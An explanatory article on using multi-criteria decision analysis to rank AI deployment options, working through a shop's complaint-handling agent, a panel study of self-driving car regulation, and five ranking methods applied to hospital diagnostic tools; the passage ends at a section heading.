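# Ranking AI deployment options when safeguards, capability and oversight depend on one another

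## What is being compared, and how the criteria depend on one another

An organisation that intends to use or release an AI system can usually do so in several ways. It can let the system act by itself or only draft text that a person then sends, add filters and access limits of varying strictness, and assign many or few people to check the results. Ranking AI deployment options means putting such arrangements in order of preference for a given organisation and purpose. The methods come mostly from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of techniques for comparing options on several criteria at once. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, describes earlier uses of MCDA to assess possible sites for radioactive waste and government services for exporters. An AI system's useful work, safeguards and oversight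 all affect one another, so an analyst who scores each separately and adds up the scores can put the wrong option first.

### Deployment options

A deployment option is one complete way of using an AI system, covering the model, who has access to it, what it may do, its safeguards and its oversight. Safeguards are technical and procedural measures that prevent or limit harm, such as filters, access limits and isolation from other systems.

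Suppose a shop wants a language model to deal with customers' complaints. The shop could choose among three deployment options that use the same model. As a drafting assistant, the model writes a reply when a clerk asks for one, and the clerk edits and sends it. As an agent that needs approval, it reads the complaint, looks up the order, prepares a reply and a refund, and waits for the clerk to approve them. As an agent that acts alone, it sends the reply and pays the refund, and the clerk can read a log of what happened.

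*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) orders such differences by the user's role, from operator to observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer can only monitor the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an argument that autonomy can be designed independently of capability. On that argument, designers can choose among these roles without changing the model, so capability benchmark results don't determine which of the shop's options to choose.

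### Scores, weights and the additive model

Analysts begin with a table that has a row for each option and a column for each criterion. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), by the UK Government Analysis Function, calls it a performance matrix. In the shop's matrix, capability gain is the useful work that an option makes possible beyond the present arrangement. Oversight capacity is the share of the system's consequential activity that people, or tools they rely on, can check well and in time to act. The matrix might look like this.

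| Deployment option | Capability gain | Safeguards | Oversight capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Faster writing; clerks still handle every case | No access to messages or payments | A clerk reads every draft before sending it |
| Agent that needs approval | Research and preparation; clerks only decide | Read access to orders; a cap on refunds | A clerk sees every proposed refund, perhaps briefly |
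| Agent that acts alone | Whole cases closed without a clerk | A cap on refunds; message filters; an off switch | Clerks read part of the log afterwards |

The analyst then turns each entry into a score, usually from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 100 for the best. Each criterion also receives a weight, a number that says how much it counts, and the weights sum to 1. The additive model, or weighted sum, combines them:

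V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Here each v is a score and each w is the weight of that criterion. An option with scores of 40, 90 and 70 under weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an overall value of 20 + 27 + 14 = 61. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful, and an option at 60 is not twice as good as one at 30. A weight is also meaningful only for a stated range of scores, which is why the Government Analysis Function's guide recommends swing weighting, where people judge how much it is worth to move each criterion from its worst level to its best.

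An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Such an option cannot come first, whatever weights are used. The Department for Communities and Local Government warns that dominance is rare in practice, so most rankings depend on weights. They also depend on compensation, meaning that a large capability gain can make up for weak safeguards in a weighted sum.

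### Factual dependence, preference interaction and correlation

Writers on MCDA often use the one word "interaction" for three different relations between criteria. They call for different treatment.

Factual dependence means that, because of how the system works, one feature of an option changes what another achieves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's clerks can properly check 40 cases a day. If the agent acts alone on one product line and closes 50 cases a day, the clerks check 80 per cent of them. If it acts alone on every product line and closes 400, they check 10 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed and the clerks are as careful as before. Under the approval arrangement, cases queue instead, because the agent can finish no more than 40 a day unless clerks start to approve without reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless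 approvals" among the open questions for the approver role. Safeguards also affect capability and oversight, since tight access limits reduce what the agent can accomplish, and a filter that stops routine errors may leave the clerks more time for unusual ones.

In *À propos de la signification des dépendances entre critères*, the decision analyst Bernard Roy describes a related kind of dependence, structural dependence, in which a common factor influences several criteria. For example, the length of a planned high-speed railway affects both its construction cost and the time that passengers save. Roy sees no need to correct for this, because the cost falls on the investor, the time saving benefits the passengers, and each matters in its own right.

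Preference interaction occurs when the value an organisation places on a gain in one criterion depends on the level of another. It can exist even if everyone agrees on the facts. In Roy's example, a manager is choosing between two job candidates. One has excellent training, but the manager has some reservations about how well he would fit into the team. The other has good training and raises no such reservations. The manager may prefer the better-trained candidate if both have one year of experience, and the better team member if both have five. Similarly, a public authority could value extra automated decisions from an AI system highly only where an official can examine the reasons for each.

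Finally, correlation is a pattern in the scores of the options in the table. If the options with the largest capability gains have the lowest oversight scores, the two columns correlate negatively. Adding one well-staffed autonomous option may remove the pattern. Roy cautions that correlations found in a fixed set of options can be specific to that set and irrelevant to the decision. The Department for Communities and Local Government describes a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and on other benefits, such as fulfilling its mission to extend life. Innovative compounds tend to score well on both. The company can still value each benefit regardless of the score on the other, so a weighted sum remains legitimate.

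Part of the methods literature does treat correlation as a kind of interaction. Marichal and Roubens, in *Dependence between criteria and multiple criteria decision aid*, write of "interactive (correlated) criteria", and *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which ranks countries, adopts a non-additive rule as suitable where criteria are statistically dependent. Labreuche (2017), in *On the interest of interacting criteria in MCDA*, lists statistical dependence as one origin of interaction and supports it with an example about students. For students who are good at mathematics, the examiner counts languages above statistics; for those who are bad at it, statistics above languages. The marks, out of 20, are these:

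| Student | Mathematics | Statistics | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 11 | 9 |

The examiner prefers B to A but C to D. Both comparisons exchange the same two marks in statistics for the same two in languages, so a weighted sum that favours B over A must also favour D over C, whatever the weights. The example proves that an additive model can fail, and it fails here because of the examiner's pair of rules. The tendency of good mathematicians to be good at related subjects may be why the examiner adopted those rules, but an examiner who saw the same tendency and always traded statistics against languages at the same rate could still use a weighted sum.

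### Preference independence

The examiner violates mutual preferential independence, or preference independence for short. As the Government Analysis Function's guide uses the term, it means that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the level of any third. An option can be written as (c, s, o), for its capability gain, safeguards and oversight capacity. If an organisation prefers (c′, s′, o) to (c, s, o) at one level of o, it must do so at every level of o, and the same must hold for the other pairs of criteria. Preferring stronger safeguards to weaker ones, all else equal, is a much weaker condition. According to *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021), an additive value function for three or more criteria exists if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent.

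An organisation may accept somewhat weaker safeguards in return for a large capability gain when people can review most of an agent's actions. When people can review almost none of them, the extra capability is worth little to the organisation, so it refuses the same trade. Because the trade-off between capability gain and safeguards depends on oversight capacity, no fixed set of weights can represent both choices.

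The Department for Communities and Local Government offers a working test for dependence between criteria: can people score the options on one criterion without knowing the scores on the others? The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to take note when somebody declines to give a judgement because "it depends". An easy yes to the test can be wrong. Roy repeatedly found that when three criteria were involved jointly, people who had seen no clear example of such a dependence understood the question poorly and answered as if none existed. Their answers could be quite different after a few well-chosen examples.

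Even when criteria are preferentially independent, adding their scores can misrank the options if each criterion was scored in isolation. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. These criteria are preferentially independent even though they multiply, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks this person which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, without mentioning the other criteria, the natural answer is 0.6. The correct answer for an additive model is about 0.447, because the person, starting from 50 years, would give up the same 40 years to rise from 0.2 to 0.447 as to rise from 0.447 to 1.

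This person would also pass the department's working test, because they answer 0.6 whatever the length of life. An organisation that values useful work roughly in proportion to the share under review can make the same error. Its analyst has to ask how much of one criterion the organisation would give up for another, and derive the scores from those trade-offs.

### Remedies and double counting

When the dependence is factual, an analyst can handle it by predicting the joint consequences of each complete option and scoring those. In the shop example, suppose that 2 per cent of the agent's refunds are wrong, and that the clerks pick cases at random and catch every error they see. At 50 cases a day, there is one wrong refund, and an average of 0.2 escape review. At 400 cases, there are eight wrong refunds, and an average of 7.2 escape. The number of uncaught errors therefore grows 36-fold when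 output grows eightfold. An analyst who scored the review team by its size would give both options the same score for oversight.

Such a forecast also changes what counts as a criterion. The Government Analysis Function wants criteria to express what people need rather than the means of getting it, so a training centre should count its training capacity, not its trainers. Safeguards and reviewers are largely means of reducing harm. According to Labreuche, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney held that dependence between criteria can be a sign that someone has scored means as ends. Keeney (1981) proposed first diagnosing the basis of the dependence, then dividing the criteria into components or replacing them with a less dependent set. In Labreuche's example of a service breakdown, the number of people affected and the duration can be combined into one measure of impact. Labreuche adds that when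 there are many criteria, finding better ones becomes very difficult, and it may be easier to model the interactions directly.

If the organisation's preferences still interact once the consequences are clear, it needs a different ranking rule. One possibility is a non-additive rule such as the Choquet integral, which can give two criteria together more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) defines these cases as positive and negative interaction. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) notes in *Interacting criteria* that such rules require additional and often harder judgements from the decision-maker. A simpler possibility is a gate, a minimum requirement that an option must meet before the organisation compares it on other criteria. The Department for Communities and Local Government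 expects that a gate will usually restore preference independence. This works if the trade-offs are stable above the minimum. For example, once every remaining option has adequate review, the organisation no longer has to judge what capability is worth without it.

Using both remedies on the same effect counts it twice. Suppose the shop's forecast already includes 7.2 uncaught errors a day for the fully autonomous option. If the ranking rule then deducts points for combining high capability with low oversight, and the only objection to that combination is the uncaught errors, those errors lower the option's score twice.

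The department devised a question for the drug company that helps to find such cases. Would the company prefer one of two compounds if they matched on everything, including financial return, except that one met a greater medical need? The shop can consider the same question for two deployment options with equal useful work and equal expected harm, where clerks check more of the work in one than in the other. If the shop has no preference, the forecast has already captured all the value of oversight. If it prefers one option, that suggests some further value, perhaps the ability to explain a refusal to a customer, which the shop can then name and include separately.

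### Published rankings of AI deployments

A limited search of preprints found no study that ranks AI deployment options on capability gain, safeguards and oversight capacity while also modelling how the three interact. Such studies appear to be scarce, though a wider search could well find some.

The closest existing work addresses related but different questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) ranks six models for each work task but does not compare complete arrangements for using them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) sorts agents that organisations build in-house into risk tiers and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) treats requirements as pass-or-fail conditions and aims to find a choice that every stakeholder accepts, without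 ranking the others.

Research on the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems has a similar gap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers mostly use their safety frameworks to make decisions about one risk at a time, and that the step of combining several risks into an overall judgement is "often absent or left implicit". A lack of metrics may be part of the reason. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found little research on quantifiable metrics for human agency and oversight, and without such a metric an analyst has no sound way to score oversight.

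## Four ways to introduce self-driving cars

A government can allow self-driving cars under different rules about who may own them, who inspects them and where they may drive. In February 2020, 19 researchers met at North Carolina State University to compare four schemes. They judged that regulated introduction would do less harm than keeping today's traffic or leaving the matter to companies. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*. They used an additive model with no interaction between criteria, but the panel scored each scheme as a complete package, which is one way to handle factual dependence.

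### The schemes and the criteria

| Scheme | Who may own autonomous vehicles | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Nobody; there are none | As now |
| Unfettered | Anyone | No regulation; companies decide how to introduce the vehicles |
| Regulated, privately owned | Individuals and companies | Inspections; certain areas only |
| Regulated, fleet owned | Commercial operators only | Stringent inspections; designated areas only |

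Ordinary cars stay on the road under every scheme. The two regulated schemes assume vehicles that can drive themselves on part of the road network, which is what level 4 means here on the scale of SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Dubljevic and colleagues left out level 5, full autonomy, because it seemed far off.

The 13 harms were road deaths, property damage, environmental damage, encroachment on living space, occupational injuries, loss of status (as when older people lose their licences), lost time, isolation, injury to others, running costs, changes to communities, opportunities for crime, and economic changes such as job losses. The eight benefits were value to society, fewer negative effects on society, user protection, environmental protection, scientific progress, community engagement, oversight and accountability, and recognition of the proper role of government.

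Veljko Dubljevic drafted this list from the literature on the ethics of autonomous vehicles and from agency reports, and the panel revised it after a pilot survey. The panel's 19 members came from political science, transport engineering, philosophy, computer science and organisational behaviour, and 15 of them co-wrote the paper. All 19 were researchers, although according to the paper, professional drivers are among the people the vehicles will affect most.

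### Scores and totals

The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey, see the group's results and then answer again. Each expert first scored the importance of every criterion on any scale they liked. The authors then rescaled each expert's scores to total 100 and used them as weights. All but a couple of the experts weighted the criteria similarly.

The experts then scored each harm under every scheme from 0 for no harm to 3 for extreme harm, and each benefit from 0 to 3 in the same way. After seeing the results, they scored everything again on a scale of 1 to 10, which the authors shifted to 0 to 9. For each expert, the authors calculated two totals:

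H(a) = sum of wᵢhᵢ(a) over the 13 harms

B(a) = sum of wⱼbⱼ(a) over the eight benefits

Here, a is a scheme, h and b are its scores for harm and benefit, and w is the weight the expert gave the criterion. Dubljevic and colleagues published the totals as charts, without the numbers, and described the order as follows.

| Scheme | Total harm | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Highest | Not scored; treated as zero |
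| Unfettered | Second highest | Lowest of the three scored |
| Regulated, privately owned | Third highest | Second highest |
| Regulated, fleet owned | Lowest | Highest |

The fleet scheme was only slightly better than regulated private ownership, but clearly better than unregulated introduction, especially on harms. The panel expected autonomous vehicles to reduce loss of status more than any other harm, because people who can no longer drive would keep their mobility. It saw no clear trend in the effects on communities, and its scores varied most on environmental damage. Unregulated introduction matched or beat the regulated schemes on only one benefit, value to society. The authors suggest this is because the panel expected deregulation to bring the most innovation and investment.

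The paper calls it "problematic" that the experts weighted harms and benefits together, with all 21 weights summing to one. The joint weighting doesn't affect which scheme comes first. Suppose a scheme's overall value is B − λH, where λ is the amount of benefit that makes up for one unit of harm. The fleet scheme has the highest B and the lowest H, so it wins for every positive λ. The status quo has the highest H and a B of zero, so it comes last. However, the fleet scheme's small lead over private ownership might depend on a few criteria, and a panel that gave those less weight relative to other harms or benefits could reverse the order.

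A weaker point in the method is its use of today's traffic as the zero baseline for benefits. This is harmless in an additive model as long as other schemes can score below the baseline as well as above it. However, the panel's scale started at "no benefit", so it could not show that a scheme provides less of something than today's traffic does. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to appraising public proposals, advises analysts not to set business as usual to zero and to present the costs and benefits of every option in absolute terms.

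### Sensitivity tests

The paper's only test of robustness is the second round of scoring, which used a scale of 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 3. It produced the same order, with wider gaps between the schemes. A wider gap between raw totals doesn't necessarily mean a stronger opinion, because the highest possible total for 13 harms rises from 39 to 117. The paper gives the lower figure as 52, apparently by counting four points for each harm.

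The second round was also not independent of the first, because the same people answered after seeing the earlier results. In the preprint, Dubljevic and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha for each survey, a measure of how closely answers to a set of questions rise and fall together. Alpha rose from 0.863 to 0.916 for harms and from 0.901 to 0.941 for benefits, and they suggest that the shared feedback may have had an effect. A high alpha is not evidence that the forecasts are right.

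The paper doesn't report whether the ranking would change under different weights. The experts disagreed on the weights, with one giving the greatest total weight to the harms and another to the benefits. The raw data and software are online, so an analyst could calculate the ranking under each expert's weights in turn, or leave out one criterion at a time, and count how often private ownership overtakes fleets.

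### Swing weighting

The experts gave points for how important each criterion seemed to them, whereas swing weighting requires people to judge how much it is worth to move each criterion from its worst level to its best. Suppose a city has to choose among several ways to introduce self-driving cars and cares about road deaths, driving jobs and traffic delays. The figures in this example are invented.

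1. The analyst fixes the worst and best level of each criterion. The schemes range from 50 road deaths a year to 20, from 4,000 lost driving jobs to 1,000, and from 60 hours a year in traffic for each commuter to 40.
2. The panel imagines a scheme that is at the worst level on everything and decides which single criterion it would most like to move to the best level. It chooses road deaths, so that move receives 100 points.
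3. The panel rates the other moves against this one. It considers the move in jobs 40 per cent as valuable and the move in traffic 20 per cent as valuable, so they receive 40 and 20.
4. The analyst divides each rating by the total of 160. The weights are 0.625 for deaths, 0.25 for jobs and 0.125 for traffic.

These ratings imply that the panel would rather prevent 30 deaths than have both of the other improvements, by 100 points to 60. The analyst can ask whether the panel agrees and revise the ratings if it doesn't.

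Now suppose every scheme would cause either 20 or 21 deaths a year. The panel can still say safety matters most, but the move from the worst death toll to the best now prevents one death instead of 30. If the panel values each prevented death equally, that move is worth 100 ÷ 30, or about 3.3 points. The other two moves are still worth 40 and 20 points, so the weight of road deaths falls from 0.625 to about 0.05.

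An analyst who kept the old weight would choose the wrong scheme. A scheme with 20 deaths and the worst levels of job losses and traffic would score 62.5, and one with 21 deaths and the best levels of both would score 37.5. With the correct weights, the first would score about 5 and the second about 95.

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government supplement to the Green Book, makes the same point about buying a family car. Safety should have a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, even though most buyers would call it highly important. The Government Analysis Function says inexperienced practitioners often make the mistake of weighting criteria by their names, and it considers the results invalid.

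The autonomous-vehicle panel had a fixed range for every criterion, from no harm to extreme harm. Its weights would be swing weights if the experts had compared the importance of going from no harm to extreme harm on each criterion, but the paper doesn't describe such a comparison. The meaning of "extreme" is also unclear. If extreme property damage is as bad as extreme loss of life, the scores already include the importance of each criterion, and multiplying by a weight counts it twice. If "extreme" means the worst that property damage can plausibly get, the experts needed a description of that level before they could weigh it against the extremes of the other criteria.

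### UK guidance on when to use MCDA

The UK government withdrew its older guidance on multi-criteria analysis in May 2024 and replaced it with a supplement to the Green Book, according to *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2024). The supplement recommends multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) where a choice involves several objectives, both measurable and qualitative criteria, and people with different perspectives.

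For public spending, the UK government limits multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to the longlist, the stage at which officials reduce many possible options to a few. Officials first discard choices that fail a minimum standard. If no remaining combination is clearly best, they can use MCDA to rank the choices. They then have to compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit analysis, which expresses costs and benefits in money, or by cost-effectiveness analysis, which expresses only costs in money. *The Green Book 2026* keeps this division. It describes MCDA with swing weighting, conducted with an expert facilitator, as one possible method for the longlist, and recommends against simple weighting and scoring.

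The guidance also separates two roles that the autonomous-vehicle panel combined. Subject experts judge how each option would perform, while decision stakeholders say how much the differences matter. The Government Analysis Function allows one person to take both roles, but wants experts to keep their preferences out of their judgements of performance. A transport engineer may be well placed to predict crashes under a fleet scheme, but that expertise gives them no special authority on how many jobs a city should give up to prevent a crash.

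The panel also scored running costs as one of its harms, whereas guidance from the UK's Government Analysis Function keeps costs out of the criteria and compares them with the overall benefit afterwards. Under that guidance, which appeared after the study and doesn't apply in the United States, the ranking could have helped to choose a shortlist, but a final choice would also have needed an analysis of costs.

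For the last step, sensitivity analysis, the supplement provides an example in which new weights change the winner. The four criteria first have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and then 20, 60, 10 and 10. The two leading options have these scores:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | First total | Revised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
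| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |

The change favours Option C because it has the top score on Criterion 2, whose weight increases. However, an earlier table in the same supplement gives Option C a score of 40 on Criterion 1, not 80. With a score of 40, Option C totals 68.5 and 75 under the two sets of weights, and Option A wins under both. The supposed effect of the weights therefore depends on which score is correct, and an analyst who varied only the weights would miss this.

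### Scoring each scheme as a package

Regulation changes both the harms and the benefits of autonomous vehicles. Inspections can prevent crashes, and limits on where the vehicles may drive can reduce congestion in some places while leaving people elsewhere without the service. For each criterion, the expert panel scored each scheme as a whole rather than scoring automation and regulation separately. For example, the panel judged the harm from road deaths when commercial fleets run inspected vehicles in designated areas.

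Scoring each scheme as a whole avoids an error that arises when effects depend on one another. Suppose a city has 50 road deaths a year. Unregulated autonomous vehicles would reduce the number to 45, and stricter inspections of ordinary cars would reduce it to 48. Adding the two reductions gives a forecast of 43. But if inspectors can also find faults in the driving software, the combination might reduce deaths to 25. An expert who scores the complete scheme can account for this interaction, which is left out when separate scores for automation and inspection are added together.

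Packaging also makes one rule in the supplement less restrictive than it sounds. According to *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, performance on one criterion should not directly influence performance on another. Taken literally, this would exclude many useful pairs of criteria, such as travel time and pollution, because shorter traffic jams reduce both. A weighted sum can include both, as it can with the cost and time savings of Roy's railway.

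The problem comes when two criteria measure the same effect. The panel lists injury to others as a harm and a decrease in pedestrian injury and death as an example of a benefit, so a scheme that prevents such injuries can gain on both. Similarly, the regulated schemes include inspections by definition, and if these prevent crashes, the schemes earn lower scores for harm and then more points under "ensuring oversight and accountability". The extra points are reasonable only if oversight has some further value, such as establishing who is responsible after a crash.

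Even without double counting, a ranking of packages doesn't show which part of the best one put it first. The fleet scheme differs from regulated private ownership by banning personal ownership and by having stringent inspections, and either could explain the panel's slight preference. To separate the two, the panel would have had to score a fifth scheme with private ownership and inspections as stringent as those for fleets.

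Dubljevic and colleagues also didn't specify in the packages how many autonomous vehicles would be on the road, only that there would be enough to have a visible effect. An expert who imagined a few thousand taxis and one who imagined half of all traffic would reasonably predict different numbers of deaths and lost jobs, so their scores would differ even if they agreed on everything else.

Evaluating the options as packages settles the forecast of their effects, but the total score still depends on the assumptions of an additive model. One is preference independence, which would fail if a legislature cared about extra economic activity from self-driving cars only when somebody was accountable for crashes. In this study, such a view would probably count further against the unfettered scheme, which did best on economic value but worse than the regulated schemes on accountability. The effect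 on the close contest between private ownership and fleets is less clear.

The weights were applied directly to the scores, which also assumes that a step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as a step from 2 to 3. For road deaths, the last step up to extreme harm therefore counts as no worse than the first step up from none.

Finally, the additive model is compensatory, so enough time saved in traffic can make up for additional deaths. Dubljevic and colleagues quote a German ethics code for automated driving that rules out this kind of exchange, since under it "protection of individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations". They object that the code doesn't explain how to implement this principle. A ranking could implement it with a gate that excludes any scheme with more deaths than today's traffic.

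### Deployment since the study

Dubljevic and colleagues predict that regulated fleets would cause less harm and bring more benefit than the alternatives, and write that only time can tell whether this prediction is useful. They also note that several US states had begun to pass laws on automated vehicles. These laws treat the manufacturer as the driver and apply only to manufacturers that run fleets in specific areas. Of the four schemes, the laws are closest to the fleet scheme, because they restrict who can deploy the vehicles and where.

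*Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in simulated traffic, reports that highly automated vehicles now operate in some US cities. Those cities could be using any of the three schemes that include such vehicles. To tell which scheme a city has adopted, one would need to know who owns its vehicles, how strictly officials inspect them and where they may drive. Even a close match with the fleet scheme would not confirm the panel's prediction about how that scheme compares with the others. Testing the prediction would require figures for deaths, delays and jobs from places that chose different schemes.

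## Ten hospital diagnostic tools ranked by five methods

The self-driving car panel used a single ranking rule, so its study doesn't show whether another rule would have put a different scheme first. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026, *Array*) apply five ranking methods to a single choice, in which a medical institution has to pick one of ten simulated AI diagnostic tools. The tools vary in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost.

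Olabanjo and Honenberger rank the ten tools by five methods: the weighted sum, TOPSIS, VIKOR, PROMETHEE and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights and scores from pairwise comparisons. They apply each method under four sets of weights, meant to reflect realistic deployment contexts, which makes 20 rankings. They then vary the weights to see how the order changes.

Public descriptions of real models often have gaps, unlike a simulated table. *HugSelect* (2026), which proposes a way to choose among large general-purpose models, notes that studies of this type usually rank small, fixed sets of options on criteria that experts defined in advance. In large online collections of models, an analyst has to gather evidence from incomplete records and users' discussions.

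### Three tools and a weighted sum

The reason one table can produce several winners matters more than which simulated tool wins. A smaller example with invented figures illustrates this. A hospital is comparing three tools on measures such as accuracy and cost. It scores each measure from 0, the lowest level it would consider, to 100, the best level on the market. An accuracy score of 20 therefore doesn't mean a tool is right 20 per cent of the time, and a high cost score means the tool is cheap.

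| Tool | Accuracy | Fairness | Transparency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 40 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The hospital gives every criterion a weight of 0.25, and no tool dominates another. The weighted sum is 76.25 for A, 75 for B and 72.5 for C. Tool A comes first because its accuracy makes up for its poor transparency.

### TOPSIS

TOPSIS (Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution) treats each option as a point in a space with one dimension for each criterion. The best option should be close to an ideal point and far from an anti-ideal point.

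The analyst first puts the criteria on a common scale. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the usual formula:

rᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ / √(x₁ⱼ² + x₂ⱼ² + … + xₘⱼ²)

Here xᵢⱼ is the entry for option i on criterion j, and m is the number of options. The analyst multiplies each r by the weight of its criterion to get a value v. As *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) explains for a version of TOPSIS that accepts verbal ratings, the ideal point has the highest values on benefits and the lowest on costs. The anti-ideal point has the reverse. The analyst then calculates:

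D⁺ᵢ = √(sum over j of (vᵢⱼ − ideal valueⱼ)²)

D⁻ᵢ = √(sum over j of (vᵢⱼ − anti-ideal valueⱼ)²)

closenessᵢ = D⁻ᵢ / (D⁺ᵢ + D⁻ᵢ)

Closeness runs from 0 at the anti-ideal point to 1 at the ideal point. The hospital's scores already share a scale, so its analyst can skip the first step and set the ideal point at 100 on every criterion and the anti-ideal point at 0. Equal weights cancel out of the ratio.

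| Tool | Distance to ideal | Distance to anti-ideal | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.8 | 158.4 | 0.71 |
| B | 50.0 | 150.0 | 0.75 |
| C | 81.9 | 157.2 | 0.66 |

Tool B now comes first, because squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total. Tool A falls short of the ideal by 5, 15, 60 and 15 points. The 60 points on transparency are 63 per cent of its total shortfall but 88 per cent of its squared distance. A hospital that uses TOPSIS accepts that large shortfalls should count for disproportionately more, whether or not anyone has asked its doctors. If the analyst measured distance by adding up the differences without squaring them, closeness would equal the weighted sum divided by 100, and A would come first again.

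The weights are also squared, so doubling a criterion's weight relative to the others quadruples its relative contribution to the squared distance. People may not expect this when they set the weights.

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) notes that analysts can choose the ideal points, the distance measure and the scaling. Scaling can greatly affect the result. Suppose one tool is 95 per cent accurate and costs £100,000 a year, while another is 90 per cent accurate and costs £50,000. Under the usual formula, the accuracies become 0.726 and 0.688, and the costs become 0.894 and 0.447. With equal weights, the gap in cost is almost 12 times as large as the gap in accuracy, and the cheaper tool wins, with a closeness of 0.92 against 0.08. Now suppose the analyst keeps the same weights but records the same accuracies as error rates of 5 and 10 per cent. These become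 0.447 and 0.894, which are as far apart as the costs, so the two tools tie.

### VIKOR

The name VIKOR abbreviates a Serbian phrase for multi-criteria optimisation and compromise solution. Like TOPSIS, the method compares options with an ideal, but it keeps two kinds of shortfall apart. The weighted shortfall of option i on criterion j is:

sᵢⱼ = wⱼ × (best levelⱼ − levelᵢⱼ) / (best levelⱼ − worst levelⱼ)

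The analyst adds an option's shortfalls to get a total, S, and also notes the largest of them, R. A parameter v between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

Qᵢ = v × (Sᵢ − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − v) × (Rᵢ − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The option with the lowest Q comes first. Analysts often set v to 0.5, which gives these results for the three tools, again with 100 and 0 as the best and worst levels:

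| Tool | Total shortfall S | Largest shortfall R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2375 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

At v = 1, only the total counts, so the order is the same as under the weighted sum. At v = 0, only each tool's worst shortfall counts. Tool B ranks ahead of Tool A when v is below about 0.66. The choice of v depends on how much the hospital minds a single weak point compared with the overall level, which the hospital has to decide because measuring the tools cannot settle it.

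VIKOR does not enforce a minimum standard as a gate would, even though it considers each tool's largest shortfall, because it multiplies each shortfall by the weight of its criterion. If fairness had a weight of 0.05, a tool with the worst level of fairness would have a fairness shortfall of only 0.05. That is smaller than any of Tool B's shortfalls in the table, so the failure would have little effect on the tool's score.

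The full VIKOR method also checks how decisive the result is. With m options, the leader's Q should be at least 1/(m − 1) below that of the next option. For three tools, the required gap is 0.5, but Tool B leads Tool A by only 0.15, so the analyst should report both as compromise solutions. Similarly, *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* (Luo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when people and machines share a decision and several options have similar scores, the system should show people those options instead of resolving the tie itself.

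### PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE, the Preference Ranking Organization Method for Enrichment of Evaluations, compares the options two at a time. For each criterion, a preference function converts one option's lead over another into a number between 0 (no preference) and 1 (full preference). The simplest function gives 1 for any lead, however small.

On each criterion, the analyst calculates an option's net flow, which is its average preference over the other options minus their average preference over it. The overall net flow of option a is then:

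φ(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₙφₙ(a)

With the simplest function and three tools, the best tool on a criterion gets 1, the middle one 0 and the worst −1.

| Tool | Accuracy | Fairness | Transparency | Cost | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Tool C has moved from last place to first. It beats Tool A by only 5 points each on fairness and cost and trails it by 75 on accuracy, but this function counts all three differences equally. Using it means judging tools by which one scores higher on each criterion, regardless of the margin.

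An analyst can change that judgement by choosing another preference function. If the hospital ignores differences of up to 15 points and treats any larger one as a full preference, Tool C's leads over Tool B on fairness, transparency and cost no longer count, because each is exactly 15 points. B's lead on accuracy still counts. Tool B then comes first with a net flow of 0.125, followed by A at 0 and C at −0.125. If preference instead rises in proportion to the lead, becoming full at 100 points, PROMETHEE ranks the tools in the same order as the weighted sum, with A first. PROMETHEE can therefore put any of the three tools first, so a report that names the method but not its preference functions omits much of what determined the ranking.

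Net flows also depend on which other options are on the list, and this can cause rank reversal.

### Weights, scaling and the method

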